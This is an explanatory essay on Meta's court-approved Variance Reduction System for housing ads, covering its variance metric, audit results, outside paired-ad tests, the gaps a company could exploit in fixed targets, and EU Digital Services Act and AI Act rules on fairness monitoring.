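A court-approved agreement left Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, with much less discretion. In June 2022, the US government sued the company over how it delivered housing ads. It was the Justice Department's first case about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing, but in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) it agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to bring the mix of people who saw each housing ad closer to the mix of people who could have seen it.

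Ad delivery resembles recommendation in that software predicts who will respond to what. But an advertiser chooses the target audience and pays for a limited number of impressions (single displays of the ad), and ads compete in an auction for each one. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

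total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts + ad quality score

Meta usually sets the bid for each user on the advertiser's behalf. Even if an advertiser targets everyone in a city, the ad may reach mostly women because the system predicts that women are more likely to click on it.

The settlement also addresses a different fairness question, namely who sees an ad, rather than how well the ad suits them or how much exposure the advertiser gets. Meta can answer this from its record of impressions, so missing labels and ambiguous clicks are not a problem.

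The settlement compares two sets of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that set who saw the housing ad. Each eligible user counts in proportion to the total number of ads they saw in those 30 days, which gives every group an expected share of impressions. The difference is then

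variance = ½ × sum over groups of | expected share of impressions − actual share of impressions |

Variance here means the share of an ad's impressions that would have to move between groups to match the baseline, not the statistical quantity of the same name. Suppose an ad targets equal numbers of men and women, but the women see 150 ads a month on average and the men 100. The women's expected share of the impressions is 150/250, or 60%. If they receive 70%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.

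This baseline reflects existing differences in how much people use the platform, so if a group uses it less because the platform served it badly, the group's expected share falls too. The baseline also starts from the advertiser's chosen audience, so it can't be used to detect bias in the targeting. The settlement dealt with that separately by restricting the targeting options and ending the use of a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

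While an ad runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the variance and makes corrections by raising or lowering the bid for particular users. For example, an ad with a bid of 2, a 1% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.01 has a total value of 0.03, so it loses to a rival with 0.035. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the value rises to 0.04 and the ad wins. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postal areas.

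### Targets and results

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced targets that Meta had to meet in stages for the share of housing ads with a variance of 10% or less and the share with a variance of 5% or less. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

| Ads within the limit | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
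|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. The targets for race were not very strict, since 14.5% of the larger ads still had a variance above 10%. Guidehouse had also confirmed compliance for September to December 2023, and its next report did the same for January to April 2024.

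Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the last decimal place, but both used Meta's counts of impressions for each ad and group, so the match does not show that the counts were correct. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, had limited means of checking the counts and received no information about costs.

Guidehouse examined parts of the process with invented data. Meta estimates each eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, and its sampling was consistent with random selection, but some samples were much smaller. Guidehouse treated 385 users as the minimum because that number gives a margin of error of five percentage points, but this margin is as large as the stricter limit on variance. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3 points, or somewhat more once the users are weighted by the ads they saw. Guidehouse calculated that the small samples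 could not have inflated the results enough to hide a missed target.

The arrangement gave the reviewer some independence. Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to consent, and neither side could propose a firm that it had already used in the case. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the cause and the remedy. After two failures in a row, the parties could begin a dispute process that might end in court.

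The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no filing after January 2023, so the parties had apparently neither ended nor extended the agreement by the time of that update. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the VRS after the term expired. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded in September 2026 that Meta still had special rules for housing ads. But those rules apply to advertisers, and do not show whether Meta still corrects ad delivery or whether anyone outside the company checks it.

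### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. They used ads for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services instead of housing, because Meta can reject undeclared housing ads. They tested six ads for two attributes (race and gender) with three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

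| | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Race tests with variance above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Race tests with variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Gender left less to correct, since variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS.

The researchers could not observe the true baseline, so they assumed that the VRS works and estimated the baseline from the average delivery of the ads that had it. This makes those ads look closer to the target. The change in delivery doesn't depend on that assumption. For example, the share of Black users in the hair product ad's audience fell from 60–65% to 43–44%.

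On average, however, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. (With a fixed budget, these are largely the same loss.) In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less often. Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. The exact percentages may not hold for larger campaigns, because the tests used small budgets and the two ads in each pair had to go to different audiences to avoid competing.

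Meta had also chosen to apply the VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as an employment or credit ad instead, 55–60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result with no correction. This comparison used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the VRS corrected audiences less where no outside target applied.

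### What European law requires

The European Union's rules cover more kinds of recommender than the US settlement did, but they are less specific. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first of these had to comply from late August 2023. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and the assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute.

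The assessment before launch has to rely on offline tests, simulations or small live trials, which are imperfect predictors of what happens after launch. The yearly assessment can use live data. Under Article 35, a platform that finds a risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it, which may include testing and adapting its recommender.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. In principle, researchers could request the impression counts by group that Imana and colleagues had to estimate. The act does not apply to recommenders in the US.

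None of these articles names a fairness measure or sets a limit. A platform could compare age groups by nDCG, by clicks or by survey answers, and get different results from each. Yan and colleagues describe the yearly assessments as covering fairness issues, but the right to non-discrimination mainly protects people from unequal treatment on grounds such as sex, race, age or religion. It probably gives little protection to an independent artist who gets less exposure because a major label gets more. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed found such cases, where no law sets the goal, harder than those the law covers.

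The AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring continuous monitoring. Article 72 makes providers of high-risk AI systems collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, to check that it still meets the act's requirements. Article 15 covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release, and requires providers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs.

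Most recommenders of songs, films or products are not high-risk systems under the act, but systems that place targeted job ads or filter job applications are. LinkedIn's candidate ranking would probably be high-risk too. The act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine training and test data for bias, but again gives no fairness formula or permitted gap. Technical standards may eventually supply more detail.

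These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027. Another law firm, VdA, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that the act applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028.

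### The case for outside monitoring, and the objections

Yan and colleagues cite research showing that some companies avoid measuring unfairness when no law requires them to, because a bad result could increase their legal liability. Even engineers who want to measure it have little time to do so. The difference between Meta's housing ads and its employment and credit ads suggests that an outside requirement can change these priorities. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility. Meta had the VRS ready about six months after the settlement, which supports this view, although the correction also reduced reach.

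Measuring a racial gap raises a privacy concern, because a company has to know or estimate people's race, and a database of such labels could leak or be used for other purposes. To address this, Meta stored no estimates of race in its user database, added random noise to the totals and gave the reviewer, Guidehouse, only aggregate figures. This protects users but makes the results harder to check. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate had to be before a user was counted as a member of a group, but it could not test this on real individuals.

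Paired test ads need no internal data, but they raise privacy questions. Imana and colleagues built their audiences by uploading personal details from North Carolina's public voter records to Meta. In Europe, the 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes bias easier to measure, but it also means more organisations will handle sensitive data.

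The second objection is cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement gives companies more time without fixing this. The burden is probably greatest for small companies, which may have no fairness or legal team. The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem by requiring audits only of very large platforms. Some useful checks are also cheap. The 36 main pairs in the Meta study cost at most $1,440 in advertising, not counting the researchers' time.

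Correcting unfairness can cost more, and the cost may fall on someone other than the company, as it did on Meta's advertisers and users. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an ad's budget instead, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS did. At least part of the extra cost therefore came from Meta's design rather than from the fairness requirement.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can meet a fixed target without achieving its purpose. Imana and colleagues identify three ways in which Meta could have done this:

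- The target counts impressions, not people. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if the expected shares are equal.
- All ads above the minimum size count equally. Meta could ignore the largest 19% of ads and still meet the 81% target for race.
- Nothing in the target prevents the system from showing an ad to fewer people in every group.

To estimate the size of the second gap, the researchers used a sample of 32,867 US political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 19% of ads with the most impressions accounted for 78.9% of the total, so a system could leave these ads uncorrected and still meet the target, while affecting only about a fifth of impressions. This estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do. The rules allowed Meta to choose ads this way, but there is no evidence that it did.

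Better targets would close these gaps. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached, setting separate requirements for small and large campaigns, and guarding against levelling down, for example by not allowing total impressions to fall. But any published formula may have other, undiscovered weaknesses.

If regulators avoid formulas altogether, as European law largely does, a company can choose whichever measure makes its system look fairest, and two auditors can reach different conclusions about the same recommender. The interviews also suggest that engineers tend to follow clear instructions and postpone acting on vague advice. A fixed target, combined with outside tests of things it leaves out, such as cost and the number of people reached, would reduce both problems.
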